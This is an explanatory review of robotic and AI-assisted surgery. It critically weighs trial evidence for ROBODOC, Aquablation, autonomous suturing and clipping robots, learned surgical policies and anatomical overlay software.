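| Mean tilt of the stem relative to the thighbone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Patients needing repeat surgery for dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

As its designers had promised, the robot left patients with legs closer to equal in length and with straighter stems. The robot group also scored better on one hip questionnaire at six months and on two at 12 months, but by 24 months the groups were level on all three. In the robot group, 18% of patients had a dislocation, compared with 4% in the other group.

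The figure of 61 excludes the 13 patients whose surgeons abandoned the robot. This weakens the comparison, because those hips may have been unusual. But the exclusion does not explain the dislocations, because even if none of the 13 patients had one, the rate would still be 11 of 74, or 15%.

Honl and colleagues blamed muscle damage. In every repeat operation, surgeons found a rupture in the tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. This finding is suggestive, but no patient in the manual group had repeat surgery for the same reasons, so there were no tendons to compare. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*, a gait study, provides evidence against this explanation. Six months after surgery, 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 conventional patients showed no significant difference in how far they moved the leg outward while walking. With groups that small,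 the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the damage may have depended on how each surgical team exposed the bone.

If Honl and colleagues were right about the cause, a more accurate cutter would not have helped, because the plan covered only the cavity in the bone and not the muscle that surgeons had to move aside for the robot to reach it. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since ROBODOC's successors use different registration and surgical approaches, but it is still a good reason not to treat a well-placed implant as proof of a good operation.

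### Aquablation

The prostate surrounds the urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the bladder, and often grows with age until it blocks the flow of urine. In the standard operation, transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), a surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and removes the excess tissue with an electrically heated tool. Aquablation removes this tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water, using the AquaBeam robot or its successor, Hydros.

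The surgeon inserts the handpiece through the urethra and an ultrasound probe into the rectum, and locks both to arms attached to the bed. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017), the surgeon then finds the main landmarks on the live ultrasound image and sets the jet's sweep angles, width and depth. Software turns these settings into a cutting profile. The surgeon starts the jet with a foot pedal, and motors turn the nozzle and move it along the urethra. During the cut, the surgeon can adjust the pump's power and watch progress on ultrasound and through a small camera.

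Registration is simpler than for a hip because the surgeon draws the contour on an image taken with the patient already in position and the handpiece in place, so there is no earlier scan to match. But the prostate is soft, and if it shifts after the surgeon draws the contour, the jet may cut in the wrong place. The surgeon has little time to notice, since the cutting takes about four minutes on average. The FDA lists perforation of the bladder or rectum and removal of the wrong tissue among the risks, and requires makers to train surgeons in how to override or stop the cut. Before the clinical trial, the maker, Procept BioRobotics, tested the jet on potatoes and then on eight beagles.

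AquaBeam's maker now limits how deep a cut the surgeon can plan in some areas, a decision it previously left to the surgeon. Until 2024, a surgeon could plan a cut deeper than the depth set earlier in the planning, and lines on the screen would flash as a warning. The version described in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM Robotic System (AB2000)* (2024) blocks such a plan in the middle of the prostate and at the neck of the bladder, but not in the median lobe, a part of the prostate that can bulge into the bladder.

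Hydros goes further, with an optional AI feature that outlines the prostate's outer edge and places four landmarks, including the start and end of the treatment. The surgeon can move the landmarks and has to authorise the treatment. One protected zone surrounds the verumontanum, a small mound where the ejaculatory ducts open into the urethra. The surgeon can change the zone's length but not its default orientation. Innolitics' *HYDROS Robotic System (HY1000); HYDROS Handpiece (HH1000); HYDROS TRUS Probe (HU1000)* (2025) lists bench, simulated-use and cadaver tests of the version with an updated AI model, but no clinical data. Surgeons can approve a computer's contour with less care than they would take in drawing their own, and those tests do not show how often that happens with patients. The FDA cleared a further version of AquaBeam on 23 June 2026 (FDA, *AQUABEAM Robotic System*, 2026).

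### The WATER trial

The main evidence for Aquablation comes from WATER, a trial at 17 hospitals and clinics in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Researchers randomly assigned men with prostates of 30 to 80 mL to Aquablation or TURP; 116 men had Aquablation and 65 had TURP. The men and the staff who assessed them did not know which operation each man had received until three years later. Gilling describes the five-year results as final in *Five-year outcomes after aquablation compared to TURP*.

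*Five-year outcomes for Aquablation therapy compared to TURP* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2022) reports urinary symptoms on a scale where 35 is the worst score. At six months, scores had fallen by 16.9 points after Aquablation and 15.1 after TURP. This showed that Aquablation was no worse than TURP, within a preset margin of 4.7 points, but not that it was better. At five years, the improvements were 15.1 and 13.2 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

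Within three months, 26% of the men who had Aquablation met the trial's definition of a complication, compared with 42% of those who had TURP. Nearly all of the difference came from loss of ejaculation, which affected 7% of men after Aquablation and 25% after TURP. Other complications that needed at least drug treatment were about as common in both groups, at 20% and 23%.

Gilling and colleagues reported that, over five years, 6.0% of the Aquablation group needed more treatment for returning symptoms, compared with 12.3% of the TURP group, and described this as a 51% lower risk. In their year-by-year breakdown, six of the seven Aquablation patients who needed more treatment had another operation and one started medication. Of the eight TURP patients, one had another operation and seven started medication. Repeat surgery was therefore more common after Aquablation (5.2%) than after TURP (1.5%).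 The numbers are too small to show a real difference, but they don't support the idea that Aquablation makes a second operation less likely.

Procept BioRobotics paid for the trial, and six of the paper's authors had past or current consulting agreements with it. The pandemic also reduced follow-up in the last two years. But the trial was randomized and blinded, which makes it much stronger evidence than most surgical robots have.

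WATER tested the whole treatment, so it cannot show how much the robot contributed. Gilling and colleagues attribute the loss of ejaculation after TURP to heat damage, and a water jet produces no heat. The protected zone may also have helped preserve ejaculation. A surgeon holding a water jet by hand might have achieved some of the same benefit, though probably less consistently.

Because the jet uses no heat, it does not seal blood vessels. The surgeon has to stop the bleeding after the robot has finished, and patients' results depend partly on the method used. Chan, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the safety and efficacy of Aquablation*, combined 15 studies with 1,580 patients. Overall, 2.5% needed a blood transfusion and 4.1% had to return to the operating room. The transfusion rate was 8.4% in studies where surgeons relied on traction from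 a catheter balloon and 1.5% where they sealed the bladder neck with cautery. The balloon studies were older and included only 131 patients, so other differences between the studies may explain part of that gap.

A newer trial, *WATER III* (2026), compared Aquablation with laser removal of the enlarged tissue. The two treatments relieved symptoms similarly, but 14.8% of men had ejaculation problems after Aquablation, compared with 77.1% after laser surgery. The urologist Cosimo De Nunzio welcomed the results in comments reported by the European Association of Urology, but cautioned that follow-up had lasted only three months.

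### Robots that adapt the cut

In both procedures, the machine follows a path that is fully planned before cutting starts. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that path with step-by-step commands for knee replacement, which requires six flat cuts in the bone. They trained a vision-language model on recordings of 21 operations that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. At each step, the model receives the scans, the planned cuts, live camera images, the tracked positions of the bones and tool, and the state of the robot's joints. It outputs a command to move, align or cut. A separate rule blocks the cut command until the tool has a valid alignment.

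The researchers ran the system seven times on artificial knees and counted a cut as successful if its surface was on average within 1.5 mm of the plan. Four of the six cuts succeeded every time. The cut across the top of the shinbone and one of the angled cuts at the end of the thighbone each succeeded in only four runs. Overall, 36 of 42 cuts (86%) succeeded. But a patient needs all six cuts to succeed, and that happened in between one and four of the seven runs, depending on how the failures overlapped.

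Most of the system's success came from the live data. The basic model succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 12% when given the scans and plan, 68% when given the live data instead, and 86% when given both. Relying on live data also makes the system vulnerable to drifting sensors and to tracking markers that disappear from view, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The artificial knees they used had no blood or soft tissue to hide a marker. ArthroCut is an interesting demonstration, but these results are far too weak to justify using it on a patient.

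Companies are already testing autonomous bone cutting on patients, apparently with more conventional planning. In July 2025, Monogram Technologies announced the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw, performed in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reported that it was part of a trial planned to cover 102 operations with three months of follow-up. The claim to be first applies only to saws, since milling robots had been cutting bone without a guiding hand for decades. Three months is long enough to detect early infections and many dislocations, but not to find out whether implants loosen over the years.

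The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version of Monogram's robot in March 2025. Zimmer Biomet (2025), which bought Monogram, expected to start selling this version with its own implants by early 2027. On 6 November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a technology category that it calls "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy". None of these labels shows whether a robot can change a cut after the surgeon has approved the plan, which is the more important question.

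With ROBODOC, the surgeon approves a particular cavity in a particular place. With ArthroCut, the surgeon would still approve the surfaces to be cut, but would leave the route and the order of small movements to the model. If a robot could also change those surfaces during the operation, for example because the ligaments turned out tighter than expected, the surgeon would have to approve a range of possible cuts and the software's rule for choosing among them.

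A cut can end up farther from the plan than such a range allows. Suppose a surgeon lets the robot move a cut by up to 2 mm. Ordinary errors in registration, tracking and cutting add to that, so with the error budget above, the saw could end up nearly 5 mm from the original plan without any malfunction. Moving one cut on the thighbone may also mean moving the others, because together they have to match the inner faces of a single metal implant.

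Surgeons already revise plans during operations. A urologist who sees on ultrasound that too much tissue remains can order another pass of the water jet, but the machine cuts again only after the urologist has looked at the result and made a new decision. An adaptive bone-cutting robot could work the same way if it stopped and showed the surgeon each proposed change, though stopping would use up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

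## Learned systems that operate on soft tissue

Soft tissues such as the bowel, gallbladder and blood vessels, unlike bone, change shape during an operation. They move with every breath, stretch when an instrument pulls on them and swell as the operation goes on. Blood blocks the camera's view of the surface, and fat hides the ducts and vessels underneath.

Even a small change in the tissue can ruin a fixed plan. If a robot plans stitches 3 mm apart along a 40 mm edge of bowel, and a pull then stretches that edge by 10%, the far end moves 4 mm, more than the gap between two stitches. A robot for soft tissue therefore has to keep updating its plan, or work without a detailed plan and react to each new camera image.

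### STAR, which planned its stitches and asked for approval

STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, sews two cut ends of bowel together, a join surgeons call an anastomosis. Gaps in the join can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, described a keyhole version and tested it on live pigs. Engineers wrote most of its rules by hand, but it used a neural network to detect when the bowel had stopped moving between breaths.

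One robotic arm held a motorised stitching tool, and another held a camera that measured the bowel's shape and tracked fluorescent markers on its surface. When the bowel was still, the software generated two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are hard to prevent. It discarded any plan in which the tool would collide with tissue, and the operator chose from the rest.

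After each stitch, STAR measured the bowel again. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm, the software prompted the operator to start and approve a new plan. If a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position slightly and repeated the stitch. In the pigs, the operator also had to approve each firing of the needle.

| Measure | STAR (four pigs) | Surgeon with handheld instruments (one pig) |
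|---|---|---|
| Stitches | 86 | 21 |
| Corrections to the needle's position | 29 (0.34 per stitch) | 9 (0.43 per stitch) |
| Average time | 62 min | 26 min |
| Pressure the join withstood a week later (test limit 1.2 psi) | 0.12, 0.23, 1.2 and 1.2 psi | 1.2 psi |

The operator had to correct about one stitch in three, by an average of 3.9 mm. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. The pig results only weakly support this, because two of STAR's four joins failed at less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. With only one pig for comparison, the results don't show that STAR was worse either.

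The team made a better comparison on artificial bowel, in which STAR made five joins, surgeons using handheld instruments made four, and surgeons using da Vinci made four. STAR needed 0.17 corrections per stitch, compared with 1.03 by hand and 0.44 with da Vinci. It took 55 minutes on average, about as long as surgeons working by hand (51) but much longer than those using da Vinci (32).

STAR's stitches were also more evenly spaced relative to the average gap, but the surgeons' gaps varied less in millimetres. STAR's gaps averaged 3.05 mm with a standard deviation of 0.80 mm, or 26% of the average. The surgeons using da Vinci placed their stitches closer together, with gaps averaging 1.58 mm and a standard deviation of 0.65 mm, or 41%. The relative measure is reasonable because closely spaced stitches naturally vary less, but the gaps' actual size matters because the bowel leaks through them.

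STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt in artificial bowel and 66% in live pigs. Saeidi and colleagues attributed the lower rate in pigs to problems absent from the artificial bowel, such as tissue too swollen to fit in the tool's jaws, escaping gas and differences in the animals' size.

### Learning from demonstrations

STAR's engineers had to anticipate how the tissue might move and program a response. Imitation learning replaces much of that work with examples. A person performs a task many times by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images and the instruments' movements. Training then adjusts a neural network, called a learned policy, until the movements it outputs for each image are close to those the person made. If the tissue shifts, the next image changes, which changes the robot's next movement.

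Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford used this method in 2024 for the Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT), which controlled da Vinci instruments. NVIDIA's *New AI Research Foreshadows Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports that they trained it on 20 hours of video and movement data to lift tissue, handle a needle and stitch. On chicken and pork, it also picked up a dropped needle and continued, which it had not been trained to do. This evidence is anecdotal, and NVIDIA makes the processors that the team used, but it suggests that such a policy can do somewhat more than repeat its training examples.

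Skilled people rarely make mistakes while demonstrating, so the recordings contain few images of, say, a gripper that has just missed the tissue. When the policy makes a small error, the next image differs slightly from the training images. This makes the next movement less reliable, and the instrument drifts further from anything in the training data. The policy outputs a movement however strange the image is, so detecting unfamiliar situations requires a separate safeguard.

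### How SRT-H works

SRT-H, the successor to SRT, addresses this weakness with deliberate mistakes in the training data and a second network that issues corrections in words. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, applied it to the stage of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes and cuts the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood.

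*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) published the training data and divided the stage into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then performs eight tasks for each tube: placing three clips, making one cut, and returning to a starting position after each of these four actions so that staff can load a new clip or change the instrument.

Two research assistants, neither a clinician, recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on gallbladders from 34 pigs after a surgical resident trained them. To repeat a task many times on the same organ, they used clips that did not lock and stopped each cut before the scissors closed, making the real cut only in the last repetition. They performed the task normally in 13,188 demonstrations. In the other 5,155, they started with an instrument in the wrong place, as if a grasp or a clip had just missed, and showed how to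 recover.

The high-level policy chooses what to do. Every three seconds, it receives the five latest images from the main camera and produces three outputs, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI:

- the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself
- a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, chosen from 18 types of movement.

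The low-level policy generates roughly the next two seconds of motion from an instruction and from images taken by the main camera and two small cameras mounted on the instruments. The instruction is the task if the flag is "no" and the correction if the flag is "yes". In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once. The high-level policy issues a correction, and the robot then clips only one.

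The high-level policy sends instructions to the low-level policy in ordinary words, so a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking, without taking over the hand controls. If the surgeon says that the left gripper should come closer, the low-level policy responds as it would to the same instruction from the high-level policy. Speaking takes a second or two, so this works better for adjusting a slightly misaligned clip applier than for responding to a vessel that has started to bleed.

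### The test on eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without anyone steering it, although people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. Eight successes are impressive for such a long sequence, but too few to rule out an unacceptable failure rate.

The high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time and correctly determined whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction doesn't necessarily ruin the task, because the policy issues a new instruction three seconds later. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also still worked when the researchers changed its starting position or added a blood-like dye.

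In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but was about 41% slower. The researchers modified the robot's instruments so that they would not clip or cut, which let the surgeon work on the same organs. The comparison therefore covers how the instruments moved, not how good the clips and cuts were, and a shorter path does not in itself benefit a patient.

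This test left out much of a real gallbladder removal. The robot did not enter the abdomen, separate the gallbladder from the liver or close the wound. Before the training data were recorded, a person cleared away the tissue around the duct and artery so that both were plainly visible. The researchers excluded the organs with unusual anatomy, such as a duct and artery that crossed, which were about 10% of the total. A third robotic arm held the organ still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp on the duct stopped bile from leaking. Because the organ was outside the body, it also did not bleed or move with breathing.

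The most important omission from the 17 tasks is telling the cystic duct from the main bile duct. SRT-H's instructions refer only to a "left tube" and a "right tube", so the system relies on a person having exposed the correct two. A robot could complete all 17 tasks and still seriously injure the patient by clipping and cutting the main bile duct.

### How errors compound

Long procedures are hard to automate because every step has to work. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. For 17 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%, so the robot would fail in roughly one operation in six.

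A robot that can correct its own errors is much more likely to complete the whole sequence. If it detects and repairs 80% of them, a 1% chance of error per step becomes a 0.2% chance of a lasting error, and the sequence succeeds about 97% of the time.

| Chance that a single step succeeds | All 17 succeed, with no corrections | All 17 succeed, if the robot repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84% | 97% |
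| 95% | 42% | 84% |
| 90% | 17% | 71% |

A robot that could not correct its mistakes would need 99.94% reliability at each step, or about one failure in 1,700 steps, to finish 99% of operations. It is probably easier to build a robot that recovers from a missed grasp than one that almost never misses, and the SRT-H paper argues for building robots that recover.

The calculation is only a rough guide. The steps are not fully independent, since a gallbladder that is hard to grasp may also be hard to clip. Errors also differ in whether the robot can repair them. It can repeat a missed grasp but cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct. A robot that repairs 80% of its errors is still dangerous if the remaining 20% are mostly cuts of this kind.

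Experiments with needles show the same pattern. In tests reported in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, reached the needle in every trial, picked it up in 85%, and then regrasped it in only 55%. The paper's new method raised the regrasp rate to 60%. On a second task, in which the material deformed as the robot pulled on it, the method raised success from 55% to 80%.

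Test procedures can hide how errors compound from one task to the next. In *SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for complete suturing, researchers reset the robot by hand after each failed task before starting the next. This measures each task fairly, but it does not show how often the robot would finish a suture unaided. When a person replaced the high-level policy and gave the instructions, the results hardly changed, so the main limit in that system seems to have been moving the instruments rather than choosing the next task.

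### General-purpose robot models

Kim and colleagues trained SRT-H for one stage of one operation. Doing the same for every stage of every operation would take an enormous number of demonstrations. Many researchers are therefore trying vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, train it further on data from many robots doing everyday tasks, and then fine-tune it on a smaller number of surgical demonstrations. They hope that a network that can already pick up a cup on request will need fewer examples to learn to pick up a needle.

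So far, the results are poor. *SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four such models and tested them on eight tasks in a simulator, with 50 trials per model on each task.

| Simulated task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Touch a tissue site to cauterise it | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
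| Pick up gauze, with similar objects nearby | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle, with similar objects nearby | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the correct part of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Move an object to a set place | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Put gauze on a bleeding point | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

OpenVLA located tissue and vessels well but often failed to close its gripper properly. None of the four models learned to turn the gripper to suit a thin, curved needle. Extra objects worsened the models' performance, most clearly for π0, whose score on gauze fell from 76% to 0%. Sun and colleagues also blame the view through a surgical camera, which is narrow, is often blocked by instruments or tissue, and conveys depth poorly.

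The models were also sensitive to wording. π0.5 did worse at picking up gauze when the researchers changed "pick up" to "lift", and worse still when they gave more detailed instructions. This matters if surgeons are to correct robots by voice, because a surgeon will not always use the phrase from the training data during an operation.

These scores probably understate what such models can do. Sun and colleagues had only about 800 demonstrations for all eight tasks, compared with 18,000 for SRT-H's single stage, and trained each model on several tasks at once. When they trained SmolVLA on the gauze task alone, its success rate rose from 0% to 82%. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025. However, the test was too easy in one respect, because the simulator attaches an object to the gripper once the two are in suitable positions. A model could therefore succeed with a grip that would crush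 real tissue.

### Learning from surgical video

Surgical videos are plentiful, unlike robot demonstrations, but they show an instrument without recording the movements that a robot would need to copy. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated those movements by fitting a three-dimensional model of the instrument to each frame.

The estimated position of surgical scissors was off by 9.5 mm on average, a large error in work on ducts a few millimetres wide. But the policies learn from the change between one frame and the next, so a constant error, such as an estimate that is 9 mm too deep in both frames, cancels out.

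Chen and colleagues trained three policies to cut a clipped duct or artery, first using 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder and then adding 700 video clips. They tested each version 20 times on each kind of tissue and counted a trial as a failure if they stopped the robot because it seemed likely to damage something.

| Policy | Normal pig gallbladder, without and with video | Unusual anatomy or incomplete clearing, without and with video |
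|---|---|---|
| ACT, a smaller network with no general pre-training | 15%, 70% | 15%, 50% |
| π0, a general-purpose robot model | 0%, 35% | 10%, 20% |
| GR00T-H, a robot model with surgical pre-training | 20%, 55% | 25%, 50% |

Policies trained without video often misjudged depth or went for the wrong tube. Adding video made both errors less common and improved all three networks, but even the best policy failed in six of 20 trials on normal tissue and in half of the trials on unusual tissue. The smallest network did as well as the pre-trained ones or better, possibly because general training on household objects is of little use for cutting a duct.

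The video clips for this task came from ImitateCholec and were laboratory recordings of the same kind of organ as in the test, so the result is weak evidence about learning from hospital video. On a needle task, where most clips came from other public collections, the average gain was smaller, at 29 percentage points on pig tissue and 14 on chicken with fake blood. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when the researchers kept the images but set all the estimated movements to zero, so the policies were learning from the movements as well as from the look of real tissue.

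Another weakness of policies that depend so heavily on images is that altered camera images can mislead them, as Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*.

In *SurgAM*, Song, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,915 video sequences to mark where in an image an instrument should pull tissue aside, place a clip or apply suction. The network chooses only the location, and a conventional controller then moves the instrument there. On artificial organs, the robot pulled a lung aside in all 50 trials and, after surgeons had exposed a vessel, clipped it in 49 of 50. The one failure happened when the camera moved and the vessel was briefly out of sight.

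These rates are much higher than SurgVIL's, but the tasks were simpler and the researchers had fine-tuned the network on the same artificial organs. The design may still make supervision easier, because a surgeon could reject the marked area before the instrument moved, whereas a policy like SRT-H's goes straight from images and an instruction to movement.

### Tests on live animals

Learned policies have operated on living animals. Long, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation and used them on a live animal to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) reports a policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits, using an instrument that cuts with electric current.

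The demonstrations came from a surgeon who operated on four live rabbits with ordinary handheld instruments rather than a robot. Small sensors on the instruments recorded how they tilted, turned, slid in and out, and opened and closed. This produced 849 usable demonstrations totaling about 135 minutes. The policy then controlled two general-purpose robotic arms operating on four other rabbits.

The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at handover, before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation without visible problems.

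The policy took between 15 and 34 seconds to grasp and lift the appendix, bring up the cutting instrument and make the cut. The surgeon placed the instruments beforehand, watched throughout and could take over at any time. The software also blocked the electric current unless several conditions were met, including that the instrument's jaws were closed.

The surgeon also pressed a key to move the policy to the next phase. Yee and colleagues had built a network to do this from the camera images, but in the live rabbits its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. SRT-H's high-level policy had chosen the right task 97% of the time on gallbladders outside the body. The operations, cameras and networks were all different, so the gap cannot be attributed to living tissue alone. In the most advanced of these animal experiments, the robot moved the instruments, but the surgeon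 still decided what they should do next.

The policy fails more often when it has the wrong phase. In the team's simulator, it lifted the appendix in 81% of trials when it received the correct phase and in 31% when it relied on a network trained on the demonstration videos to identify the phase. Timing errors reduced success even more. In an early version, the sensor measuring the instrument's depth lagged those measuring its angle by about a third of a second. When the researchers trained the policy without correcting for this lag, it succeeded at lifting in only 19% of trials.

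The usual check on a learned policy compares its predicted movements with recordings of a surgeon. This check could not have shown a developer or a regulator the timing problem, because the policy with the uncorrected timing scored slightly better on it. The same thing happened when the team let training change more of the network that processes images. The predictions moved closer to the surgeon's movements, but the share of simulated trials in which the robot strained dangerously against the port rose from 6% to 69%. Each figure comes from only 16 trials, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

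Practice on dead tissue was also of limited use. With only a quarter of the live-animal demonstrations, a policy first trained on rabbit cadavers predicted the surgeon's movements better than one without that training. With half of the demonstrations or more, there was almost no difference, and both versions passed the same checks before use. If that holds for other operations, developers will need many recordings from living patients before a learned policy can operate on a patient.

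## AI that advises the surgeon during an operation

Some surgical software analyses the camera picture or a scan during an operation and shows the surgeon where a structure lies, where cutting is safe or how close an instrument is to an artery. The surgeon still makes every movement, but the display may influence those movements.

Gallbladder removal shows why such advice could matter. A surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct may cut it, which can lead to infection, repeated operations and sometimes death. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in keyhole surgery. The analysis traced 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion and only a small minority to poor technique alone, so a steadier instrument would have prevented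 few of them.

### From picture to overlay

Software that works from video usually relies on segmentation, in which a neural network estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to a given structure. Surgeons first trace the structure on hundreds or thousands of still frames, and training adjusts the network until its outlines are close to theirs. During an operation, the software repeats the estimate on each new frame and draws a line around the pixels whose likelihood passes a threshold.

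Because the network is trained on surgeons' drawings, it learns where they thought the structure was, including their mistakes. The images also show only the visible surface. If fat covers a duct, the software can at best guess the duct's course from what surgeons drew on similar images.

Navigation systems use sensors to track the instrument and show its position on a CT scan taken before the operation. Some also label organs on the scan and warn the surgeon when the instrument gets close to one. If the scan is misaligned with the patient's body (a registration error), both the displayed position and the warnings shift.

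To score an outline, researchers compare it with one that surgeons drew. The usual measure is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area of software's outline + area of surgeons' outline)

A perfect match scores 100%, and two outlines that do not overlap score 0%. Sensitivity is the share of the surgeons' area that the software also marked. Precision is the share of the software's area that the surgeons had marked.

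### Safe and unsafe zones in gallbladder removal

Before cutting the cystic duct and artery, surgeons are supposed to reach the "critical view of safety". To do this, they clear the triangle of tissue between the gallbladder, the liver and the main duct, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Many surgeons do not achieve this view. In one set of 431 videos described by Cosma and colleagues, only 4.33% showed it completely.

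GoNoGoNet, a segmentation network, marks where to dissect as the surgeon works towards that view. According to the review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, GoNoGoNet's developers took ten frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals. Three expert surgeons marked the safe and unsafe areas, and a fourth checked their work. The "Go" zone lies in the triangle, beside the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the "No-Go" zone is deeper, towards the main ducts and vessels of the liver.

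In internal tests, GoNoGoNet's F1 score, which is equivalent to Dice for pixels, was 70% for the Go zone and 83% for the No-Go zone. On outside cases, the scores fell to 58% and 80%. Sensitivity for the Go zone was only 52%, so the network missed almost half of the tissue that surgeons considered safe. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, because accuracy counts every pixel, including the background. If the Go zone fills 5% of the picture, software that never marks anything is 95% accurate.

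Missing safe tissue is a fairly tolerable mistake because it mostly slows the surgeon down. A later model, listed in *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, tended to make the opposite mistake of marking unsafe tissue as safe. Its sensitivity was 82% but its precision was 48%, so about half of what it marked as safe lay outside the zone drawn by a panel of experienced surgeons. Its F1 score was 57%, almost the same as GoNoGoNet's. The two models were tested on different videos, but a hospital that compared only their F1 scores would not see that the later model tended to make the more dangerous error.

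Researchers have also run GoNoGoNet on 11 videos of operations that injured a bile duct and 11 that did not. Surgeons in the injury cases had worked outside the Go zone more often. However, some of the contacts that caused the injuries were inside it, so the overlay would not have warned the surgeon every time. The study could not show whether a surgeon who saw the overlay would have acted differently.

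Other overlays leave more of the judgement to the surgeon. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (2026), Sonoda, Abe and colleagues trained a network on 73 videos to highlight the gallbladder's surface and an "alert zone" near the main ducts. Eureka, a Japanese system, colours tissues by type and leaves the surgeon to work out where to cut. Surgeons at St Mark's, a British bowel hospital, were the first to use it outside Japan, according to The Independent's *UK-first operation uses AI tool dubbed an 'extra helping arm'* (2026).

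Some software goes further than GoNoGoNet and assesses whether the surgeon has reached the critical view. In 40 planned operations, one such network's output matched the surgeons' reports in 33 of the 34 cases where they reported reaching it, and in all six where they did not. Those six cases matter most because approval of an inadequate view could encourage a surgeon to cut the wrong duct, but they are far too few to show how often the network makes that error. Software that wrongly approved one inadequate view in three would still classify all six correctly about 9% of the time.

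None of the 39 evaluations that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. This is partly because major injuries occur in only about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. A trial would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%.

### The London pituitary operations

The pituitary gland sits in a bony hollow called the sella, at the base of the skull. Surgeons reach it through the nose and open the front of the hollow to remove a tumour. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run on either side, and a cut into one can kill the patient or cause a stroke.

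Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery had removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour while an AI system analysed the live video (*London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*). McElroy (2026) described technology that gives feedback on next steps (*UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation*). The brain tumour charity brainstrust pointed out that the AI did not perform the operation.

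The trial's results, published in October, describe a narrower role for the software. It outlined the sella and, in later operations, the carotid arteries, and the team used it for training and education, not to support the surgeon's decisions (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026, *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*).

Two trainee neurosurgeons labelled 2,157 frames from 110 earlier patients, and a senior neurosurgeon spot-checked the labels. The results were very uneven on 13 patients whose frames the team kept out of training.

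| Structure | Sensitivity | Precision | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sella, where the surgeon enters | 88.0% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Carotid arteries, which the surgeon must avoid | 13.6% | 54.3% | 21.8% |

The score for the sella is about as high as is useful. In an earlier study at the same hospital, which used different images, agreement on the sella's outline had a Dice score of 85.2% for two consultants and 76.4% for trainees. Above that level, a better score may mostly mean that the software has copied the habits of particular labellers.

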